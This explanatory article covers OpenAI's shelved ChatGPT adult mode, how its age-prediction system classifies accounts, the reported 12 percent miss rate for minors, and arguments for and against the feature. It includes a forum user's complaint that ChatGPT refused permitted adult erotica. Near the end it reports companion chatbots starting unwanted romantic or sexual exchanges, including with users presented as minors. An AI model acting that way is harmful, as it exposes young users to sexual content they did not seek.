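# Age verification errors and the halting of ChatGPT's adult mode

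## What adult mode was and how ChatGPT guesses a user's age

Adult mode was a planned feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that would have let adults have sexually explicit text conversations with it. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system for keeping minors out had at one point classed about 12 percent of them as adults. Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. According to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the feature still had no launch date in September, and ChatGPT's usual limits on erotic content still applied.

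OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages, which it calls age prediction, is separate from adult mode. It started running on ChatGPT two months before adult mode was halted and is still running. It determines which accounts get a more restricted version of the chatbot. Adult mode would have added a second, more sensitive use.

### What adult mode would have allowed

Adult mode covered text only. An OpenAI spokesperson described it to the Wall Street Journal as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of the same Journal report, describes the ban on explicit images, voice and video as applying at launch, so OpenAI may have left open the option of expanding the feature later. OpenAI was trying to allow erotica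 while still blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and child sexual abuse.

Adult mode had other names. Its internal name was reportedly "Citron mode" (Engadget, *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*). Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) mentions an option labelled "Naughty chats", which the site had found traces of that February.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the feature in a post that promised "erotica for verified adults", as Futurism quotes it. But The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI's approach relied on age prediction rather than hard identity checks. If that is right, many users would have gained access without verifying anything, because a model predicted from their accounts that they were adults.

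### How age prediction works

Four months before the rollout, Altman (2025) outlined the basic idea in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. OpenAI would estimate age from how people use ChatGPT and give the under-18 experience to anyone whose age was in doubt. Most of the details come from two OpenAI pages: *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published when the rollout began, and *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page the company has kept updating since.

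ChatGPT first relies on the age users give at sign-up. It is for people aged 13 and over, and anyone who gives an age under 18 immediately gets the restrictions for minors. Age prediction applies to everyone else, including teenagers who entered a false year of birth. OpenAI calls it an extra safety check, and it can override the date of birth a user supplied.

The model then combines several signals. OpenAI's January list had four main ones:

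- the age the user stated
- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is typically active
- patterns of use over time

The help page adds a fifth signal, the general topics the user talks about. Homework questions every weekday evening from an account opened last month, for example, might hint at the user's age, but OpenAI doesn't give the signals' weights on either page. In January, OpenAI said that running the system shows which signals improve accuracy, and that it keeps refining the model as it learns. An error rate from one month may therefore not describe the model a few months later.

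Other companies do much the same thing. The Age Assurance Technology Trial was an independent Australian test of more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, and the Australian Government published its full report. *Part E* of the report, which covers guessing age from behaviour and context, found that some systems could sort users into under-13s or under-18s with high reliability, using signals such as the complexity of a user's language and the timing of sessions. Results depended more on the quality of the signals than on the maturity of the technology, and some systems risked bias where signals tracked culture, language or income. These findings make OpenAI's approach plausible, but they don't show how accurate ChatGPT's own model is.

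The system also has no behavioural history to analyse for a brand-new or incognito user, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Biometric Update's trade-press article *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*. The reader asked how many prompts it takes to reach a reliable conclusion, and neither OpenAI page gives a number.

The model uses the signals to estimate whether an account likely belongs to someone under 18. The system then classes the account, rather than the person using it at the time, as a minor's or an adult's. A classifier like this normally computes a score, and its makers choose the threshold at which it switches from treating a user as an adult to treating them as a minor. The share of minors it classes as adults is its miss rate, and the reported 12 percent is a miss rate. The share of adults it classes as minors is its false alarm rate.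 Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

OpenAI updates its age predictions, so an account that has had the adult experience for months can switch to the restricted one. The account stays active, and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and said it would default to the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident or had incomplete information. It repeated this to Fortune (2025) in October, as critics asked how it would keep children away from adult material, and again at the rollout in January. The later version of the help page describes the prediction without restating the default, which may be only an editing choice. The default doesn't help if the model confidently takes a 16-year-old's account for an adult's,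 and OpenAI chooses how unsure the model must be for the default to apply.

An account on the under-18 side gets the teen protections. These reduce exposure to:

- gory or graphically violent material
- viral challenges that might tempt minors into something dangerous
- role play with a sexual, romantic or violent theme
- portrayals of self-harm
- material that pushes extreme ideals of beauty, harmful diets or mockery of people's bodies

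The limit on sexual role play is the one relevant to adult mode, because it blocks what adult mode would have offered. Since August 2026, the protections have been part of a separate experience called ChatGPT for Teens, whose launch Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Parents can add controls, such as quiet hours, only if they link their account to their child's.

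### The way back for adults

An adult whom the system has mistaken for a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking firm. The user opens the account settings, selects "Verify age" and follows Persona's steps. In January OpenAI described this process as taking a selfie. The help page now lists a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both.

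When a user uploads a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo on it with the user's selfie. The document has to show the user's full name, date of birth and face, though users may cover the identity number. Someone who can't take a selfie can use a document instead. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but never the images.

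Once Persona confirms that the user is 18 or over, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so no behavioural check remains on anyone who borrows the account afterwards. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in teen mode early on and worried that getting out of it would invade their privacy.

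Users can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on without going through Persona. The appeal mostly corrects cases where an adult is treated as a minor. These errors tend to come to light because the adult has a reason to complain and can select "Verify age" in settings. A minor treated as an adult has no reason to complain, and the settings page doesn't show that option for accounts the system already counts as 18 or over. OpenAI mentions a separate notice that requires some users to verify, but its help page doesn't explain who receives it. Apart from any cases caught through that notice, minors mistaken for adults go undetected unless someone looks for them.

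### Prediction, estimation and verification

These checks are collectively called age assurance. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), uses the term for any set of methods for verifying, estimating or inferring a person's age so that an organisation can decide what the person is eligible for. ChatGPT appears to use all three types of method.

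| Method | What it relies on | Where ChatGPT uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Account data and behaviour | In the background, on accounts whose owners have not verified their age |
| Facial age estimation | A picture of a face, without establishing whose face it is | Persona's selfie check, when Persona asks for no document |
| Age verification | Evidence of a date of birth, such as a government identity document | Persona's document check |

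OpenAI puts both Persona routes under "verify your age", although a selfie alone can presumably yield only an estimate. When the user also uploads a document, the selfie is used to check that the document belongs to them. This is face matching, and it establishes identity. Facial age estimation analyses a face without using it to identify the person, a distinction Biometric Update drew in its coverage of British rules. *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, guidance from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, also lists facial age estimation and photo-ID matching as separate methods.

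Specialists use the term "age inference" for what OpenAI calls age prediction, and Biometric Update's article on the rollout put ChatGPT's model in the same category as YouTube's. A later piece, Biometric Update's *How we talk when we talk about age assurance*, objected to the word "prediction" because a prediction concerns the future and a website needs to know how old its users are now. The objection is fair, but "age prediction" is OpenAI's name for the system and the least ambiguous label for it.

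Press reports use looser terms for age prediction, including in coverage of the 12 percent figure. Engadget attributed the errors to OpenAI's "age verification technology". Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, attributed them to an "age estimation feature", and The Decoder wrote of "age detection". The Decoder's short news item on the January rollout, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, switches from "age prediction" to "age verification" from one paragraph to the next.

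The 12 percent figure describes a model's guesses about accounts. It doesn't measure how often minors get past a passport check or a face scan. Someone who reads that "age verification" failed 12 percent of the time could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that about one minor in eight had beaten a document check.

### Timeline

- 16 September 2025: OpenAI publishes its first plans for age prediction.
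- 14 October 2025: Altman announces on X that ChatGPT will allow erotica for adults, with release planned for December. The post came hours after OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which introduced an eight-member group of outside advisers, the Expert Council.
- December 2025: OpenAI delays adult mode for the first time. The new target is the first quarter of 2026.
- 20 January 2026: OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the EU to follow some weeks later.
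- 6 March 2026: OpenAI confirms a second delay, a date given in QOSHE's *OpenAI's delayed 'adult mode' underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026).
- 15 March 2026: The Wall Street Journal publishes its report with the 12 percent figure.
- 25 or 26 March 2026: The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web dates that report to Wednesday the 25th, while Sriram, writing for Reuters, dates it to Thursday the 26th. OpenAI itself confirmed the halt on the Thursday, according to the AFP story in The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

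## The case for opening explicit chat to adults behind an age gate

The argument for adult mode goes roughly like this:

1. Adults can legally read and write erotica, so OpenAI needs a good reason to stop them doing it in ChatGPT.
2. Protecting minors is a good reason. But if OpenAI gives everyone rules strict enough for a 14-year-old, it treats adults as children.
3. If OpenAI can tell adults and minors apart, it can give adults more freedom and minors more protection.

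OpenAI made some version of each claim between 2024 and 2026, though it never published the argument as a list. ChatGPT's users made the same claims, usually more bluntly.

### Where the idea came from

OpenAI raised the possibility long before Altman announced the feature. In May 2024 it wrote in the first version of the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer explicit content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, an OpenAI model lead who helped write the document, explained to NPR that she wanted people to have as much control as possible, short of breaking the law or violating other people's rights (Michigan Public, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*).

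In one example in the document, ChatGPT refused to write a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. Jang suggested that perhaps it should write the story, as a form of creative expression. She ruled out deepfakes, and said that whether OpenAI might ever allow porn depended on the definition of porn. OpenAI was still making that distinction two years later, when its spokesperson called adult mode's output smut rather than pornography.

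OpenAI went further in February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented its revised rules as a defence of intellectual freedom. It argued that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, as long as the model does no significant harm. OpenAI also wrote that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. Users quickly found this passage and quoted it in a forum thread, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*

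### Treating adults like adults

Altman made the argument most fully in his September 2025 essay on teen safety, freedom and privacy. He started from a conflict between OpenAI's goals of privacy, freedom and protection for teenagers. Internally, the company described the freedom goal as "Treat our adult users like adults".

He gave two examples. ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. It shouldn't give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. A teenager should get neither the flirtation nor the story, even for creative writing.

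In both examples the right response depends on the age of the person asking, so any single rule will be wrong for somebody. A strict rule stops a novelist from getting help with a chapter, while a loose one lets a 14-year-old in distress get around the safeguards by calling the request fiction. I think this is the best part of OpenAI's case, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting erotica.

Altman also said OpenAI would extend freedom as far as it could without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. In some cases or countries it might ask for ID, which he admitted compromised adults' privacy but considered a "worthy tradeoff".

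A month later, Altman announced the erotica. *OpenAI Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT* (Romero, 2025) reproduces his post, in which he gave a further reason for loosening the rules. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. The company now had new tools, he said, and could safely relax most of the restrictions.

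That reason complicates the case, because an age gate sorts people only by age and doesn't protect a vulnerable 30-year-old. Altman addressed this the next day, writing that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others. As The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* pointed out, he didn't explain how OpenAI would identify users in crisis.

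In the same follow-up post, he gave his best-known defence, that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to draw the kind of boundary society already draws with R-rated films. He said erotica was just one example of the freedom he had in mind, and that OpenAI would still refuse things that harm others. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) reported a separate post in which he added that users wouldn't get adult content unless they asked for it.

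The film comparison helps OpenAI more than it might seem to. Some 15-year-olds get into R-rated films, but few people think cinemas should stop showing them, because that would deny them to adults. But the comparison is imperfect, because a cinema shows everyone the same film, which someone has rated in advance, whereas ChatGPT writes new material in response to whatever the user types. A parent who learns that a 15-year-old got into a particular film knows roughly what the child saw, but a parent who learns that the child spent an evening in adult mode doesn't know even roughly what ChatGPT wrote.

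OpenAI kept defending the principle after the feature ran into trouble. When it confirmed the delay in March 2026, it said it still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published on 25 March, gave a more philosophical version of the same view. It argued that if OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of what is good for society, the company would end up deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. OpenAI therefore wanted to limit intellectual freedom only where it believed a limit was necessary, with additional safeguards for under-18s. News that it had shelved adult mode broke on 25 or 26 March.

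### What adult users said they were missing

Some of the most detailed arguments for the feature came from customers. In June 2025 a user of OpenAI's community forum posted *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, a long complaint that ChatGPT refused requests its own rules allowed. The user wanted immersive or role-played erotica in which every character was a fictional, consenting adult, but ChatGPT refused even when the request was plainly for storytelling. The user asked OpenAI to end the refusals and add opt-in settings or age gates.

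The user had a point about the rules, though perhaps a smaller one than the post suggests. OpenAI no longer listed erotica as prohibited content, a category it now reserved for sexual content involving minors, and it allowed erotica in creative and some other contexts. But it had written that it was still exploring how to let users generate erotica, which suggests it hadn't yet decided to allow the role play this user wanted. Enforcement was also uneven. In the February thread, one user reported that ChatGPT was already producing fully explicit material without flagging any of it.

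A reply to the June post made the moral case. The writer, who paid for ChatGPT Plus, objected to OpenAI "infantilizing adults" and argued that the restrictions fell hardest on lonely, unconventional or disabled people who relied on AI for intimacy or support. The reply also included a design for a "grown-up mode":

- a toggle in the settings, so that people who didn't want explicit content would never see it
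- a choice of levels, from PG-13 to explicit
- a question before anything explicit, to confirm that the user wanted it
- a paid adult tier, with the card payment serving as proof of age

These users asked for an age gate and expected to pass it, so their position is more reasonable than the caricature that they want no rules. The June post had only five likes, so it is hard to know how many such users there were.

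Broader evidence suggests a large market for something nearby:

- About one in five American adults have chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University institute whose figure appears in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).
- Nearly one in three of 1,012 US adults told a counselling company that they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported the survey.
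- Chatbots built for romantic or sexual bonding have about 29 million active users. O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, took this from research by Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab. It leaves out Character.AI and everyone who uses a general chatbot this way.
- Adult-focused AI platforms took 14.5 percent of a market that OnlyFans had dominated, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, cited the estimate, which comes from the investment firm Ark Invest.

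None of these figures measures how many users wanted erotica from ChatGPT, and the two surveys mostly count romance. Amanda Askell, who works on philosophical questions about the behaviour of Anthropic's models, complained after Altman's announcement that people often conflate erotica with romantic relationships with AI, and said that the relationships worried her more. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quoted her and argued that people had long used chatbots for sex, regardless of the terms of use, and had recently started running into guardrails.

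Some of the demand was probably for a warmer chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older model that many users were attached to, almost six thousand people signed a petition to keep it. Altman promised in the erotica post that a new version would behave more like 4o. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI might be telling these users it had heard them.

After OpenAI halted the feature, the user who started the thread *I am deeply disappointed by the indefinite delay of Adult Mode* was thinking of switching to another company, having kept a subscription after the older models ended only because adult mode was coming. Another commenter couldn't see the problem if OpenAI limited access to people over 21 who knowingly accepted the terms, and felt that it should then be a matter of personal responsibility. This is a good argument for adults, but it assumes OpenAI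 could reliably verify users' ages, which it was having trouble doing.

### The money

OpenAI also stood to gain. Altman announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). The company was losing more money than it made, and Qian told O'Brien that erotic content would bring in "quick money".

Reports often attribute the same view to Altman. The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal, wrote that he had suggested erotic content would boost growth and revenue, but it left out context that favours him. He made the remark on a podcast in August 2025 while explaining why OpenAI had resisted such content, according to an excerpt from the Journal's article in Law in Action's *Porn and Ads*.

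The interviewer, Cleo Abram, had asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. Altman said that OpenAI could do many things to "juice growth or revenue" that would conflict with its long-term goal, and that it was sometimes tempted. When Abram asked for an example, Altman paused for five seconds, then said that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet.

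Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica. Text written on request is different from an avatar, but I don't think he ever explained why the reasons for resisting an avatar didn't also apply to erotic text.

His denial is also narrower than it looks. In the October post, he denied that "usage-maxxing" was the reason for offering a chatbot that acts like a friend or uses a lot of emoji. The sentence about erotica comes in the next paragraph and has no such disclaimer. OpenAI has separately committed to optimising the model's responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but that commitment doesn't cover its reasons for launching a feature.

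A profit motive doesn't make the argument for adult freedom wrong. Publishers make money from erotic novels, and adults are still free to read them. But the profit motive does matter for the age gate, because OpenAI would have profited from opening explicit chat to adults while also deciding how accurate the gate had to be.

### How good the gate has to be

OpenAI never claimed to tell adults from minors perfectly. When the Journal reported the 12 percent miss rate, the company replied that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget.

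No age verification system is foolproof, so a single missed teenager isn't enough to condemn the feature. But the same would be true of a system that missed 2 percent of minors, or 40 percent, so this argument doesn't establish whether missing 12 percent is acceptable.

The claim about industry standards is more informative because readers can compare it with the published accuracy of other age checks. Even if it is true, it means only that OpenAI's model was about as accurate as its competitors'. The tolerable error rate depends on how the prediction is used, and a system accurate enough for recommending videos may still make too many errors to unlock sexually explicit chat.

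Calling the content smut rather than pornography makes each age-check error look less serious, because a minor mistaken for an adult would get text but no images. The distinction has some merit. Tiffany Li, a law professor, told NPR in 2024 that abuse through text was less direct and invasive than abuse through images. But she was talking about misuse such as romance scams. OpenAI's Expert Council worried mainly about emotional dependence, which a chatbot can encourage through text alone.

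OpenAI could have meant several things by a gate that works well enough:

- It misses no more minors than other companies' systems do.
- It exposes few minors to anything they couldn't easily find elsewhere.
- It keeps the number of minors who get through below some fixed limit.

A 12 percent miss rate might pass one of these tests and badly fail another. OpenAI hasn't published which test it used or a target for any of them. According to Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025), OpenAI promised in its guidelines for developers to support 18+ apps once "appropriate age verification and controls" were in place, but didn't define "appropriate".

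Adult mode could not make any teenager safer from erotica, because ChatGPT's rules were already supposed to keep explicit role play from everyone. Every minor whom the system mistook for an adult would lose that protection. This also weakens the claim that separating adults and teenagers helps both groups. The gains for teenagers came from other measures, which OpenAI introduced without launching adult mode. It published separate rules for 13- to 17-year-olds in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) and began applying its teen protections through age prediction the following month.

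An age gate gives adults some freedom but lets some minors through. Supporters can still defend that tradeoff on the grounds that the old ban didn't block everything either, and a determined teenager can find erotica elsewhere online. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told NPR in 2024 that it was better for OpenAI to offer legal porn "with safety in mind" than for people to get it from open-source models without such care, though she agreed that the risks were serious.

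Whether giving adults access to explicit chat is worth the risk depends largely on how many minors get past the age gate. The day after Altman's announcement, the investor Mark Cuban wrote that he didn't see how OpenAI could age-gate "successfully enough". OpenAI could have answered him with a target for the share of minors its age check would miss, but it never published one.

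## The case that minors would get through

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its Expert Council about adult mode, and the council unanimously opposed the feature. Its members warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. The public account of the meeting comes from a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder, summarising that report, writes in one place that the council voted and in another only that its members pushed back, so there may have been no formal vote.

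### The Expert Council's two warnings

The council was well qualified to judge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the eight original members:

- David Bickham, Digital Wellness Lab, Harvard
- Mathilde Cerioli, everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children
- Munmun De Choudhury, Georgia Tech
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Hunter College
- Sara Johansen, Stanford
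- David Mohr, Northwestern
- Andrew Przybylski, Oxford
- Robert K. Ross, a public health leader who started out as a pediatrician

Bickham studies how social media affects young people's mental health, and Cerioli studies how AI affects children's development. According to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*, none of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention, although more than forty experts had urged OpenAI to involve people who did.

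The council could only advise. OpenAI wrote when it introduced the council that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", and it had already told the members that it planned to go ahead with erotica despite their concerns.

In the meeting's most quoted line, one member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to ChatGPT users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. The remark supports the warning about dependence more than the concern about children, because a lonely 40-year-old who passes every age check could become just as attached as a teenager.

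A better age check would help with only the second of the two warnings. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”* reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman responded to the first by promising that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world.

By June 2026, OpenAI's page on the council listed only six members, not including Johansen or Przybylski. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen, the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. If she is the same person, OpenAI hired one of the feature's opponents to work on the policies she had been advising it about.

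### What staff warned about

According to the Journal, OpenAI employees worried that some people would use adult mode compulsively, drift towards more and more extreme content, or let it crowd out real friends and partners. These risks apply to adults as well as minors.

TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* reports that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, told colleagues the company's mechanisms for blocking child exploitation content weren't strong enough. She also warned that keeping teenagers out of adult material would be far harder than executives seemed to believe.

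These problems overlap. If a 15-year-old gets into adult mode and role-plays as a 15-year-old, the content filter should stop the scene even though the age gate has failed, but if the filter is weak, nothing stops it. If the teenager claims to be 25, even a good filter has little evidence that the user is a minor.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company says she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. Landymore reports in Futurism that Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false" and that OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...". TechSpot adds that OpenAI credited her with valuable contributions.

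The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that it fired her over adult mode. She ran the team that developed ChatGPT's rules and the means of enforcing them, so her warnings about how well they would hold deserve weight whatever the reason she left.

### What outside critics said about the age gate

Some critics expected minors to get past the age checks. California's governor had just vetoed a bill on companion chatbots by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator, when Altman announced the erotica. In a press release from her office, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), she called age verification systems "notoriously easy for minors to bypass", though the release cites no evidence. Jenny Kim, a lawyer whom Nolan quotes, accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs" and asked how it would keep children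 out.

A minor can get through without any technical skill by using an adult's account. *I don't want my child sexting with ChatGPT*, published in Tom's Guide, recounts its writer's discovery that her son was using her ChatGPT account. Because age prediction classifies accounts rather than people, the model could classify her account correctly and still let her son in.

Mark Cuban predicted that no parent would trust the age gate and that parents would push their children to other chatbots, according to *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica* (Roytburg, 2025). On this view, even a very accurate gate might fail commercially, because parents can't check how accurate it is. As a partial fix, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposed in *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* that both OpenAI and external auditors rigorously test the age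 prediction.

Other objections to adult mode would remain even if age checks made no errors. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group, called on OpenAI to drop the plan. Its director, Haley McNamara, described sexualised chatbots in the group's statement (2025) as "inherently risky" for users in general. In *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots*, NCOSE also urged the companies to verify ages and bar minors from open-ended chats.

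Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, hardly discussed age in his New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. He described a customer's text-based role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's models. The game's stories quickly became sexual, and some involved children or violent abduction. One analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". OpenAI then banned erotic uses of its models.

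Adler explained that the team was worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself, and that it lacked the tools to manage this attachment safely. He wanted OpenAI to prove that it now had those tools, perhaps with quarterly reports on mental health risks. The company had just published figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users, but without earlier figures to show whether anything had improved.

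Cuban and Bauer-Kahan also cared more about attachment than about explicit text. Cuban insisted that "this is not about porn" but about children developing relationships with a chatbot. Bauer-Kahan's office argued that age gates do nothing about emotional manipulation. Their argument applies to more than adult mode, because a 14-year-old can also get attached to the ordinary ChatGPT. It counts against adult mode in particular only if explicit chat makes the attachment stronger or more harmful.

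### Why a conversation might be worse than a story

An erotic story has an ending and doesn't change in response to the minor reading it. In an explicit chat, the minor helps write the scene and usually plays a part in it. The chatbot offers more of what the minor seems to like. It can also express affection, and it is available again the next night.

TechRadar described the difference as a shift from passive consumption to personalised simulation. In Adler's example, the 2021 game, the AI rather than the user sometimes started the sexual turn. These conversations are also private, and Roytburg contrasts them with TikTok and Instagram, where other people can flag what they see.

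The case closest to what critics fear involved Character.AI, another company's app for chatting with AI characters. Megan Garcia told the US Senate that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, was drawn into sexualised conversations on the app and withdrew from real life before he died by suicide. She sued the company in 2024. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, but their case, as Roytburg describes it, concerns help with suicide, not erotica. Only the Setzer case combines a minor, sexual chat and a strong attachment, and one case can't show how often this happens or how much the sexual content contributed.

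Research on other media offers some indirect support. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of violent video games in which interactivity predicted aggressive thoughts and behaviour more than passive viewing did. It also suggests that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user may make sexual and romantic chat especially compelling. Both points are reasons to expect chatbots to differ from passive media in their effects, but neither measures that difference.

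### What research has found about minors and sexual chatbots

Maheux and colleagues also produced some of the best data on how minors use AI apps. They analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into these apps between January and September 2025. The data came from Aura, a paid parental monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. Some of the researchers work for Aura. For each user, a language model labelled each day's messages in each app by theme, and the team checked its labels against those of human coders.

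About 16 percent of the users (544) had engaged in sexual role-play at least once. The researchers counted only explicit scenes that lasted at least two turns, so a question about condoms didn't qualify. About 15 percent had engaged in romantic role-play. Users typed more on days with sexual role-play than on days with any other theme except violence. Sexual role-play and violence often occurred on the same day, and the coders saw many scenes that combined them.

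Among children under 12, sexual role-play appeared in 11 to 19 percent of the daily records, depending on age. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, sexual and romantic role-play each appeared in only 2 to 8 percent. These figures don't show that 11-year-olds in general are more interested in sexual chat than 17-year-olds, because the younger children who use AI apps may be unusual. In earlier work on the same sample, only about 20 percent of 10- to 12-year-olds used such apps on their devices at all. Some records attributed to children may also come from adults using a shared tablet, or from teenagers whose parents mistyped a birth year.

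Most of the role-play happened on companion apps, but more than 50 of the young users used ChatGPT for sexual role-play and more than 100 used it for romantic role-play. OpenAI hadn't launched adult mode or age prediction at the time.

The study doesn't show what the chatbots replied or who made the conversations sexual, because the keyboard recorded only what the children typed. The researchers also didn't measure well-being. Such chats could be more common than the study found, because parents who pay for monitoring software probably supervise their children more than most parents do.

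Surveys give lower or vaguer numbers:

- Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025. Eight percent used AI companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from California's school boards association.
- In the same survey, 34 percent of the teenagers who used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a bot said or did, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported. The discomfort needn't have been about sex.
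- Nineteen percent of 1,000 high school students told the Center for Democracy and Technology that they or a friend had used AI for a romantic relationship, according to Futurism's *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a "Romantic Relationship" With an AI*. One such student could account for several positive answers, because all of their friends could say yes.

In young people's own accounts, the chatbot sometimes starts the romantic or sexual exchange. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) found that many young users of Character.AI were frustrated by bots that began unwanted romances. Some described adult characters making sexual or romantic advances to personas the users had presented as underage. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. In several accounts, a bot turned romantic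 or sexual after the user had asked it to play some other role. Some users sometimes confused memories of these conversations with memories of real events.

These findings partly support the critics. They suggest that some minors get sexual chat they don't want, which undercuts the idea that only determined teenagers are at risk. But the findings concern bots built for companionship. OpenAI said ChatGPT would give adult content only to users who asked for it, and this problem would not arise if OpenAI kept that promise.

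In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a majority of participants, seven experts and five parents, found romantic chat acceptable for minors under some conditions. They thought it could let young people rehearse social situations and explore romantic feelings, as long as the content suited their age and their parents were aware of it. Explicit chat with a minor whom ChatGPT had mistaken for an adult would fail both conditions.

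The case is weakest on evidence of lasting harm. Crossmap's *Erotica's addition to ChatGPT draws concerns over mental health risks* quotes McNamara citing a study that linked romantic or sexual AI tools to higher depression and lower life satisfaction, but she describes the link as found among adults, especially young men. People who are already depressed may also be more likely to seek out such chatbots.

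### How much harm ChatGPT would add

The best reply is that minors don't need ChatGPT to find explicit material. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 American teenagers, 74 percent had seen online pornography, as had 65 percent of the 13- and 14-year-olds. Forty-three percent had looked at it on purpose. Sexual chatbots aren't new either. Fortune (2025) reported that sexual content was a top draw for AI tools almost as soon as they took off in 2022. The case against adult mode should therefore count only the harm it would add beyond that of material minors can already get.

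For a 16-year-old who already uses a companion app for sexual role-play, adult mode might add very little. It could even be an improvement if ChatGPT blocked violent or non-consensual scenes that the other app allowed, although that depends on filters that Beiermeister thought were too weak.

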